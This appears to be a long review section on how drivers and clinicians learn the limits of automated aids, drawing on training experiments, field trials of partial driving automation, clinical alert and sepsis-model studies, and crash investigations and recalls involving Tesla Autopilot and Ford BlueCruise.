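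Truthful lists of a system's limits may also put people off using it. In interviews after the online study, some drivers with no experience of the systems were less interested in using them after the limits-based video. These drivers lose out if the system would have made them safer, although some may have judged correctly that it wasn't worth the effort. Telling people about their responsibility needn't have this effect. When Zheng and colleagues (2023) added this information to basic training on cruise control, drivers used the system more.

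Designers can do harm by making a system sound better than it is. Singer and Jenness (2020) trained one group on a system called "AutonoDrive" and described its abilities optimistically. They trained another group on "DriveAssist" and described its abilities realistically. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system and spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

### Practising the edge cases

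Hands-on training could help people recognise a system's limits while driving, which lists of limits don't teach. But practice can make people overconfident. In Singer and Jenness's study, drivers who had an on-road demonstration found it more useful than a manual or video, yet they knew no more about the limits and kept their hands and feet away from the controls for longer. A demonstration in which the car mostly succeeds may teach people that they can relax.

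Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposes an experiment in which two groups of drivers would train in a simulator. One group would practice only routine driving. The other would also face ice, snow, fog, animals and debris, and in some of these scenarios the car would give a false alarm, miss a danger, or react correctly to one the driver can't see. About a month later, both groups would return to face some of the same situations and some new ones.

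It is useful to include the system's correct but surprising reactions in training, as well as its failures. Miller points out that drivers unfamiliar with antilock brakes were sometimes surprised by how the brakes behaved and stopped them from working properly. Someone who trains only on failures might likewise fight a car that is steering around a real hazard.

Miller predicts better-calibrated trust, a more accurate mental model and better driving, but the paper is a plan and has no results. Its most valuable feature is the delayed test on new situations, which would show whether drivers had learned a general condition, such as worn paint, or had only memorised one bend.

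### Finding the cases worth teaching

Trainers must also choose which failures to show. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) wrote a program that picks a small set of teaching examples for a question-answering task. Participants worked through the examples with the AI and wrote their own guidelines for when to defer to it. Those who drew the right lessons then did better, but they may also have been more able to begin with.

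In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues had software write the guidelines. The procedure starts with cases whose right answers are known, along with the AI's answers and an estimate of when people already rely on it. The software places similar cases close together on a mathematical map. It then looks for regions where a rule such as "ignore the AI here" would prevent the most errors:

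value of a rule = errors under people's present habits − errors if they follow the rule

The most valuable lesson depends on the user as well as the system. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right on 80% of the 200 bedside films, while the aid is right on 58%. If she always accepts the aid's answer, she makes 84 errors, and teaching her to ignore it would reduce that by 44, to 40. If she already ignores it on a random half of the films, she makes 62 errors, and the same lesson would prevent only 22.

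A language model then describes each region in words. It compares cases inside the region with similar cases outside, and revises the description if it also fits the outside cases. During onboarding, users try examples from each region, see the right answer and read the rule for that region. They then work on new cases.

An experiment tested this with people looking for traffic lights in blurred road images. Onboarding raised accuracy by about 5%, but it no longer had a clear benefit when the screen also showed recommendations about when to use the AI. People who got the recommendations without onboarding did worse and took longer. When users are told to ignore the AI but not why, they can't tell when that advice is wrong.

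Onboarding did not clearly help in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model. The researchers suggest that the model's explanations already gave people clues about when to trust it. Its errors may also not have fallen into regions that a short rule can describe. Developers should therefore test onboarding against a simple summary of the system's accuracy before requiring it.

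### Planting errors during real work

Training can also continue on the job. Airport screeners examine X-ray images of passengers' bags, which are extremely unlikely to contain real weapons. In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into one of these images. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener can inspect the real bag. Screeners therefore get practice and immediate feedback that they would almost never get from real threats.

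The method was designed to test the screener's own search, but a hospital could adapt it to teach radiologists about errors in the X-ray aid. Suppose the aid leaves five tumours unmarked in every 1,000 films. The hospital could mix five archived films into each 1,000, all showing confirmed tumours that the aid also missed. Radiologists would encounter twice as many misses while reading only 0.5% more films, and they would learn about each added miss within minutes instead of a year later or never. The hospital should also add films with misleading boxes, since practice with misses may not prepare radiologists for those.

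The planted films must be old ones, because removing a box from a current patient's film could cause the error that the exercise is supposed to prevent. The software should identify each planted film as a test before the report is final and keep it out of patient records. It should also show the aid's real error rate separately, so that the extra misses don't make the aid seem worse than it is. Some radiologists may still treat an odd finding as "probably a test", so the hospital should check that they act on real findings as quickly as before.

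Image review allows all this because the picture stays still and nothing happens until someone acts on it. A steering error planted in a moving car could cause a collision, which no message afterwards could undo. Even a fake warning can be dangerous, as the crash after Payre's ransomware message showed. Carmakers should keep staged failures in simulators and on closed tracks, or show recorded ones on the screen while the car is parked.

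### Time, forgetting and updates

The control-room experiments used hours of training, which a hospital or plant can require of its staff, but drivers don't have to take any training for these systems. DeGuzman cites research on online courses suggesting that videos should last no more than six minutes. A carmaker could use a short video to explain the driver's job and one or two limits that are dangerous and hard to guess, then explain other limits when they become relevant.

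Drivers will also need reminders of system limits they never encounter, but how often is unknown. A driver who seldom uses the system may need a reminder before a long journey, while a radiologist who reads planted films every week gets reminders as part of the job.

Updates can also make a good lesson misleading by moving the error boundary. Planted films and onboarding rules are fairly easy to replace, because the hospital can run the new version on its archive and look for regions where the errors have changed. Replacing a simulator lesson requires new recordings of how the car behaves. Until those are ready, the carmaker should withdraw the old lesson and tell drivers which parts no longer apply.

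## Observation of drivers and clinicians using deployed systems

People who use a system for weeks develop habits that researchers can't see in an hour-long simulator session. Researchers study these habits by putting cameras in cars, interviewing drivers and reviewing hospital records. This lets them observe real driving and patient care, but they seldom control who uses the system, how often it fails or what else changes at the same time.

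### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, has studied drivers who borrowed cars fitted with cameras for four weeks. In its first such study, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, measured how often people handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a partial driving automation system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show these signs of disengagement as at the beginning, Reagan said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. (The article itself describes the 12 as an increase over the month, which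 is a different comparison.)

A follow-up covered 29 people in three groups, who borrowed the same two Volvos between 2016 and 2019. Group A's data had already appeared in the first study. The table gives figures from *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) for the share of motorway driving time people spent on activities that occupied their hands and eyes, such as using phones or the car's controls, handling food or grooming.

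| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 people) | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 people) | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Drivers in Groups A and B were more careful with the system on than off in the first two weeks, but less careful with it on in the last two. Drivers in Group C, from the start, spent about a third of the time doing other things while Pilot Assist was on.

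Several differences between group C and the other groups could explain the result. Group C's training stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Volvo had also updated the software twice by then. After the first update, a researcher on a test drive noticed that the steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels, bends and exits without lane lines, so later drivers probably saw fewer of the system's limits. The researchers had also changed how they recruited people, and group C drove more than twice as long on motorways as either of the other groups.

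The trend in groups A and B is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour, and those in group B for a total of 36 minutes. Group A was distracted for about 11 of those minutes and group B for about 9, so a few long distractions, such as eating breakfast, could account for much of the distracted time.

Average distraction can also rise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose five cautious drivers spend 5% of their time with the system on doing other things, and five relaxed drivers spend 25%. If everyone uses the system equally, the average is 15%. If the cautious drivers stop using it, the average rises to 25%. Across the three groups, use of Pilot Assist fell from 22 hours to 9.5, and Reagan and colleagues think the difference probably looks larger than it was because some people tried the system cautiously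 and then stopped using it.

All three groups of drivers ended up more distracted with the system on than off, although everyone had about 90 minutes of individual training. Some drivers seem to relax on the first day and others in the third week. A carmaker shouldn't design a safeguard that becomes less strict after two weeks of good behaviour, since that may be when a cautious driver starts to relax.

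### Learning when the reminder comes

Many cars with partial automation remind drivers who appear inattentive, so drivers learn about the monitor as well as the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to partial automation who borrowed a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car estimated attention from the force on the steering wheel. If it measured too little, it flashed a blue light and displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly. After up to 15 seconds, it added a tone. If the driver still didn't respond, it slowed down and disabled the automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

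Between the first week and the fourth, drivers learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before a reminder escalated. Reminders that ended at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around a first-stage reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and drivers looked away from the road more. They put a hand back on the wheel about as quickly as before (2.8 seconds after the reminder began), but took their hands off again about a second sooner once it stopped.

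In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS president David Harkey warns against training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The car had given drivers good reason to think this. In the first week, they already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminders, but weren't turning it hard enough for the sensor. A driver who gets a reminder while holding the wheel learns that the car doesn't measure whether they are holding it. By the fourth week, this had fallen to 43% of reminders. The false alarms may have encouraged drivers to let go, although the study can't show this. Some drivers stopped the reminder by toggling a button on the wheel, and a few nudged the wheel with a knee.

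The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it, because they turned to the central screen to read the message. Sound, vibration or a light near the windscreen would presumably draw their eyes away less.

Drivers learned from the harshest penalty too, but unevenly. Four of the 14 drivers triggered 16 slowdowns with lockouts, and one of them triggered 12. Nine of the 16 happened in the first week and one in the last. Three of the four drivers tried to switch the steering back on during the same trip, in two cases within two seconds, so they may not have understood the message. Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating penalties work, and the fall in escalated reminders supports this. They also suggest that reminders should start earlier and escalate faster,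 which still needs to be tested. They analysed only the moments around reminders, so they don't know whether drivers were more distracted over whole trips, and they didn't measure whether drivers became safer.

Drivers get far more practice with reminders than with the system's errors. Guy Mangiamele, who directs the vehicle-testing firm AMCI Testing, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's current system may go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. At the fourth-week rate, a driver would respond to 165 to 330 reminders before meeting one such error. The comparison is rough because the reminder rate comes from older software, but it shows why a reminder should require the same behaviour as an error would. A camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road comes closer to this than a force sensor does, although drivers may learn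 the timing of camera-based reminders too.

Drivers also learn from what happens when they intervene. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while some other systems switch off. An online survey of 1,260 owners, described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, found that people whose cars allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to expect to drive hands-free where most people would feel uneasy. Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. Owners chose their own cars, so more cautious people may have bought the brands that allow shared steering. Letting drivers make small corrections can also help them learn, because a driver who nudges the car back towards the centre of a lane with faded markings can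 feel how it responds while the system stays on.

### Trust after twenty minutes on the road

The IIHS studies recorded drivers' behaviour but not which situations they trusted the car to handle. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) measured this trust in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, with 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. Participants rated their trust in the car in 12 situations from 1 to 5 before driving, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, a city street and a country road, and also rode as a passenger.

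Drivers' trust rose for ordinary motorway driving (from 4.21 to 4.62), which the cars handled well, and for a vehicle ahead braking hard. It fell for five other situations. Among those with published averages, the largest drop was for motorway bends (from 3.63 to 2.81), where most drivers had felt the car stray out of its lane. Drivers came to distinguish better between what the car could and couldn't do, which Lee and See call resolution.

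Trust also fell for situations that nobody had encountered, such as a deer crossing the motorway (2.69 to 2.20) and driving at night (3.61 to 3.28). The drop for deer was justified, because the cars couldn't detect them. Drivers may have reasoned that a car that has trouble with bends will also have trouble with deer, or they may have learned it from the expert who sat beside them and explained the system. The study can't show which explanation is right, or whether the drop for night driving was justified, because nobody drove the cars at night.

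A carmaker could copy the procedure at the dealership, with a short drive that includes one tight bend and an instructor who explains what went wrong. That seems better than a demonstration in which everything works. But the participants knew they were evaluating the cars, and their ratings changed because of a single guided drive, so the result does not show how they would behave after two months of driving alone.

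### What drivers say has changed

Interviews can cover those later months, though only through people's memories. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australians by telephone about features ranging from reversing cameras to adaptive cruise control. The interviewees had owned their current cars for just over two years on average.

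One driver had come to rely on cruise control to stop at traffic lights, which it did whenever the car in front stopped. One day there was no car in front, and she had to brake quickly when she noticed that her car wasn't slowing for the red light. Until then, her experience had fitted two rules equally well, that the car stops at red lights and that it stops behind other cars. The obstacle outlines suggested earlier might have taught her the difference without the fright, by showing that the car was responding to the vehicle ahead.

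Others had learned to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the way was clear. This was useful in a car with a warning system, but they also did it in cars without one. A driver used to blind-spot warnings said they still assumed the lane was clear when no signal appeared, even in a car that had no such warnings. Another driver forgot that a relative's car had no parking sensors and, while reversing it, stopped millimetres from a pole.

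Some drivers adapted sensibly. One used lane-departure warnings only on country roads, because narrow lanes beside cycle paths constantly set them off in the city. Another left more room behind other cars to avoid triggering the collision alarm. A designer could support the first habit by letting drivers switch a warning off for one type of road, so that drivers annoyed by it in the city still get it elsewhere.

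In interviews with drivers, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios found more harmful changes in habits than helpful ones. The interviews show that the harmful habits exist but not how common they are, because participants volunteered through social media and email lists, and some had hardly used the features they owned. People also can't report overreliance they haven't noticed. Those who described it had usually noticed it when a near miss or a borrowed car startled them.

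### Surveys and who pays for them

Larger surveys can estimate how common a habit is, but the results depend on who was asked and what they were asked. Dagens PS's *Allt fler missbrukar bilens säkerhetssystem* (2026) reports that the insurer AXA surveyed 2,032 people in Germany, and 44% said that relying on assistance systems makes drivers less attentive. The Swedish wording leaves open whether they meant themselves or drivers in general. Almost half of those aged 18 to 24, and 63% of the young men, said they themselves had used driver assistance in order to do something else at the wheel. About a third of all respondents said that a system had helped them avoid a dangerous situation. They can't know what would have happened without it, so this figure reflects their appreciation of the systems more than the systems' effect on safety.

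The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for a second survey, from July 2026, which Economist Enterprise carried out. *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*, in The Business Times, reports that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named human misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising overstates what the systems can do. These are specialists' opinions, not evidence about owners. The survey also polled over 5,000 road users, but the result reported for them is that 88% supported stricter safety measures.

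Both sponsors have a commercial interest in road safety, which may influence which questions they ask but doesn't make the figures wrong. Neither set of published results covers what owners think their own car will do when a lane line disappears or a stopped car comes into view. A carmaker could find out by showing owners short clips of such situations, asking what the car would do next, and comparing the answers with what the software each car is running would do. Asking people whether they "understand the system" would mostly measure their confidence.

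### One car, two reliability figures

Even an owner who reads a system's published reliability may form the wrong expectation, because the figure depends on what the testers count. New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads speed limits from signs and maps and warns drivers who exceed them. EU approval is based on the share of the distance driven over which the system displays the right limit. In June 2026, the British test centre Thatcham Research published results for three cars on real roads. The worst displayed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance but after only 74.3% of the changes in the limit, according to FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*. The best scored 98.4% by distance and 90.3% by changes.

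Both figures can be true because a wrong reading doesn't last all the way to the next change. If errors begin only where the limit changes, then

share of distance with the wrong limit = share of changes misread × (average length of a misread stretch / average length of all stretches)

For the worst car, 8.7% is 0.34 times 25.7%, so its errors lasted about a third as long as the average stretch between speed limit changes. Either the car corrected itself at a later sign or it misread mostly short stretches. If limits change every kilometre on average, each error lasts about 340 metres, or 24 seconds at 50 km/h.

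The lower figure is closer to what drivers experience. A driver halfway along a ten-kilometre road already knows the speed limit, so a correct display gives her no new information. She needs the display just after the limit changes, when it is wrong about one time in four. If she had read "91% accurate" in the brochure, she might reasonably conclude after a week that her car was faulty. Overall accuracy can mislead in medicine too. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a tumour, software that never marks one is right on 98% of the X-rays but finds none of the tumours.

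Buyers would not have learned of the problem from official ratings. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* points out that the safety organisation Euro NCAP had called speed assistance in the MG ZS, the lowest scorer, "adequate". Euro NCAP is now adding tests on public roads, and Auto Express reports that these will check the accuracy of speed-limit information for the first time.

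The tested systems also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham wants carmakers to filter these out, because a car whose cruise control follows the displayed limit could brake or accelerate unexpectedly. Filtering is sensible, but it removes the errors that drivers spot most easily and leaves the plausible ones, such as 40 instead of 30. When the software rejects an impossible reading, it should therefore show that the limit is unknown rather than keep displaying the old one.

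Thatcham mainly worries that drivers who see frequent errors will switch the system off. Its engineer Yousif Al-Ani has raised the same concern about a Tesla Model Y that sometimes braked hard for hazards that weren't there. The three speed-limit tests measured only the cars, so they don't show how many drivers switch the system off or after how many errors.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals record every warning and what the user did next, whereas drivers usually keep no such record. Prescribing software alerts a doctor to an allergy, a drug interaction or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, and the doctor can override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

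A high override rate suggests many false alarms but doesn't prove it, because doctors also dismiss alerts that are right. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. If the sample was typical, then of every 100 alerts, doctors accepted 47, rightly dismissed 28 and wrongly dismissed 25.

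The share of overrides that were appropriate also varied greatly by alert type. Reviewers agreed with 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of kidney function alerts. A hospital would do well to remove most of the allergy alerts, which doctors were usually right to ignore, and find out why doctors ignore the kidney alerts. They may have learned from the useless alerts to dismiss all of them. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate might miss this difference and reduce both types equally.

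*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. But patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker and take up more time, so some of the drop may come from a lack of time rather than from what clinicians had learned about the reminders.

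### A sepsis score that followed the doctors

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it to detect sepsis early. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

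Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the cases, or 33%. About one flag in eight was therefore correct. Most of the patients it correctly flagged were already getting timely antibiotics. Only 183 flags, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, so a doctor could work for weeks without seeing a useful alert.

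Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, the health news site STAT reported. Later research found another reason experience with the original model could mislead. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) counted only the scores the model produced before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test that often means the doctor already suspects an infection. On those scores, the model did about as well as a coin toss.

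Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors were already worried. A doctor who suspects sepsis, orders tests and then sees a high score will count it as a success and trust the model more each time, even though the score may only reflect her own suspicion. To prevent this, developers could show when the score first rose and which doctor's orders came before it. They should also report accuracy separately for patients whom nobody had yet begun to treat.

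### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Clinicians may also change in ways that appear only when they work without the aid. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such software at the end of 2021.

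Doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The observed drop was six percentage points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the task.

The researchers suggest that regular use of AI made doctors less attentive without it, which would fit the drivers who stopped checking their blind spots. But with the AI on, doctors at the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also less than before. Either the software helped very little or something else lowered detection in both groups. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed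 too.

The study therefore gives hospitals a reason to check for lost skill, but it doesn't prove that AI causes it. A centre could run occasional sessions without AI, chosen at random, and tell each doctor their detection rate with and without it. Tracking these rates regularly over a year would also show whether any drop continues, which two three-month periods can't.

### Who sees the outcome

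Drivers and clinicians lack different kinds of evidence they need to learn from a system's errors. A driver who is watching sees the outcome of every bend within seconds, but she may drive hundreds of miles without meeting a serious failure. A doctor may see dozens of alerts in a day, many of them wrong, but she often doesn't find out which because feedback is selective.

Drivers need more examples of failure, either from training or from a record of where other cars of the same model have failed. Clinicians already have examples but need to learn the outcomes. Hospitals have much of this information in their own records, so a monthly message could show a doctor which alerts she overrode, what happened to those patients, and how often the alerts would have been right.

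Deployments designed to help people learn from the system's errors still seem to be rare. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes one of the closest, a tool that Penda Health introduced in its Nairobi clinics. A language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the study.

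Clinicians with the tool got feedback within minutes, while they could still act on it. But the feedback came from the AI, not from the patient's recovery, so clinicians could use it to learn about their own mistakes but not the tool's. When a clinician follows a mistaken warning, the warning disappears, as if the clinician had corrected an error. Penda also contacted patients afterwards to ask whether they felt better. Showing clinicians those answers next to the warnings they had accepted or rejected would let them learn about both kinds of mistake.

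### Separating the causes

Carmakers and hospitals could learn more from everyday use if they chose at random who gets a new system or update first. In the IIHS study, every driver who took part after Volvo updated its software got the new version, so nobody could separate the update's effect from those of training and recruitment. A carmaker that releases an update over several weeks could choose at random which cars get it first. During those weeks, the two groups of drivers would differ only by chance and by the update, and the company could compare how often they look away, intervene or switch the system off. A hospital group could likewise introduce a decision aid at its sites in random order.

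Such a rollout is ethical only if there is good reason to think both versions are acceptable, and a company shouldn't delay an urgent safety fix to run one. It also can't detect rare harms quickly unless the fleet is large. If a new version doubled a crash rate of one per million miles, 100,000 cars driving 1,000 miles a month would have about 200 crashes a month instead of 100, a difference that is easy to detect. With 1,000 cars, the company would expect two crashes instead of one, too few to tell whether the rate had changed. Companies with smaller fleets will have to judge an update by how drivers behave, and use investigations of individual crashes to learn how that behavior leads to harm.

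## Crash investigations, recalls and the design rules that followed

After a serious crash, investigators can recover the car's data, search phone records and interview relatives to reconstruct the last few seconds in more detail than a field study usually provides. Two US agencies investigate crashes involving partial driving automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and makes recommendations, which carmakers are free to ignore. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can require a recall.

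### A driver who knew where his car went wrong

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, with Tesla's Autopilot steering and controlling the speed of his Model X. To the left of his lane was a gore, a long triangle of pavement that separates a motorway from an exit and ends, in this case, at a concrete barrier. The line between his lane and the gore had faded. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives this sequence:

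| Time before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds (about 170 metres away) | Steered left towards the gore without an alert |
| 3.9 seconds (about 115 metres away) | No longer detected a vehicle ahead, and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set |
| 0 seconds | Hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph, with no collision warning or automatic braking |

The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital. A strategy game was open on his phone and its data traffic matched active play, although the logs can't show whether he was holding the phone.

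Four days earlier, he had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same interchange. The car's log for that morning shows a steering movement to the left, which he corrected within two seconds with his hands on the wheel. The log for 27 February shows the same thing. The log contained no GPS positions, so investigators worked out the place from his usual route and timing.

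The driver had noticed the error, correctly blamed Autopilot for it and named the interchange where it happened. He had also generalised from it well enough for his own commute. He may not have known that the car could make the same mistake elsewhere, but he didn't need to, because it failed where he expected it to.

His knowledge could help him only if he remembered it as he approached the gore, which someone looking at a phone doesn't see coming. He also had the game open during his commute on each of the four previous days, including the morning he wrote the text. The NTSB lists no swerve on the three mornings after that. If he learned as people do in the laboratory, three uneventful drives would have weakened the effect of the near miss, but nobody can know what he was thinking.

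Autopilot's attention check gave the driver little reason to put the phone down. On that kind of road, it displayed a first warning only after three minutes without force on the steering wheel. A car at 65 mph travels more than three miles in that time. In the last minute before the crash, it detected no force for 43% of the time and gave no warning. The NTSB named Autopilot's steering error, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on the system as the probable cause, and the ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor.

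If the car had stored the places where the driver overrode its steering, it could have warned him before the gore or prompted him to steer past it. Drivers override steering for ordinary reasons too, so the software would have to look for repeated corrections at one spot. Pooling these corrections across many cars would also let the software warn drivers who had never been there.

The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had been working. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The driver in that earlier crash hit the cushion at more than 75 mph and lived.

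Carmakers can learn from crashes that kill the driver. In 2016 and again in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer crossing a Florida highway, killing its driver. After the first crash, the NTSB asked Tesla to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to monitor drivers better. By 2020, Tesla was the only one of the six that had not officially responded to the monitoring request.

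### Autopilot's crash record

NHTSA looked for patterns across many crashes. It reviewed 956 that people had reported by August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, it set 489 aside because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three types:

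| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, and 14 people died in them. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the 211 crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Records of the driver's actions were available for 135 crashes, and in 82% of these the driver had satisfied Tesla's attention checks but braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

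The third type of crash shows how a control can teach drivers the wrong habit. Autopilot resisted when a driver turned the wheel, then switched off its steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of 55 such cases analyzed in detail, the car crashed within five seconds of the override. The other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver made a correction, then resumed automatically, so the driver didn't have to work out which functions were still on.

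NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because the company combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that people could use almost anywhere. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which may lead drivers to expect more than the system can do.

### A recall that drivers could partly undo

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

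- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, so that overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models

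Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, including crashes of all three types. In tests with the cabin camera covered, its test centre had found that warnings began no sooner or later with the new software than with the old. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that choice. This part was the one-pull option, the change most directly aimed at the 111 crashes that followed an accidental override.

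By January 2026, Tesla had installed the new software on 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many drivers use the one-pull option or pay more attention.

The 20 crashes after the recall don't establish whether it worked. They amount to four or five a month, compared with about 17 a month in roughly the last year of the main investigation, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. But the later count was preliminary, NHTSA may not yet have received reports of some crashes, and cars got the new software at different times. A fair test needs the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply week by week.

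### Stationary cars and blinded cameras

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera watches their eyes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. The NTSB's chair said they happened in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 and in Philadelphia on 3 March. Three people in the stationary vehicles died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact, according to the agency's account in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight*.

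The NTSB found that overreliance contributed to both crashes. CNN (2026) reports that the Philadelphia driver was also intoxicated and using a phone, and that the monitoring systems in the cars had missed glances away from the road. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* notes that the Philadelphia car was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB asked Ford to change BlueCruise to reduce speeding and keep drivers more attentive, and asked the government to set performance standards for partial automation.

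A car with an eye-tracking camera may still fail to detect distraction. Designers need to test whether it catches the glances that real drivers make, such as looking down at a phone with the head still facing forward. Owners are unlikely to learn their car's limits from experience, because a stationary car in a fast lane is so rare that most will never find out how their own car handles one.

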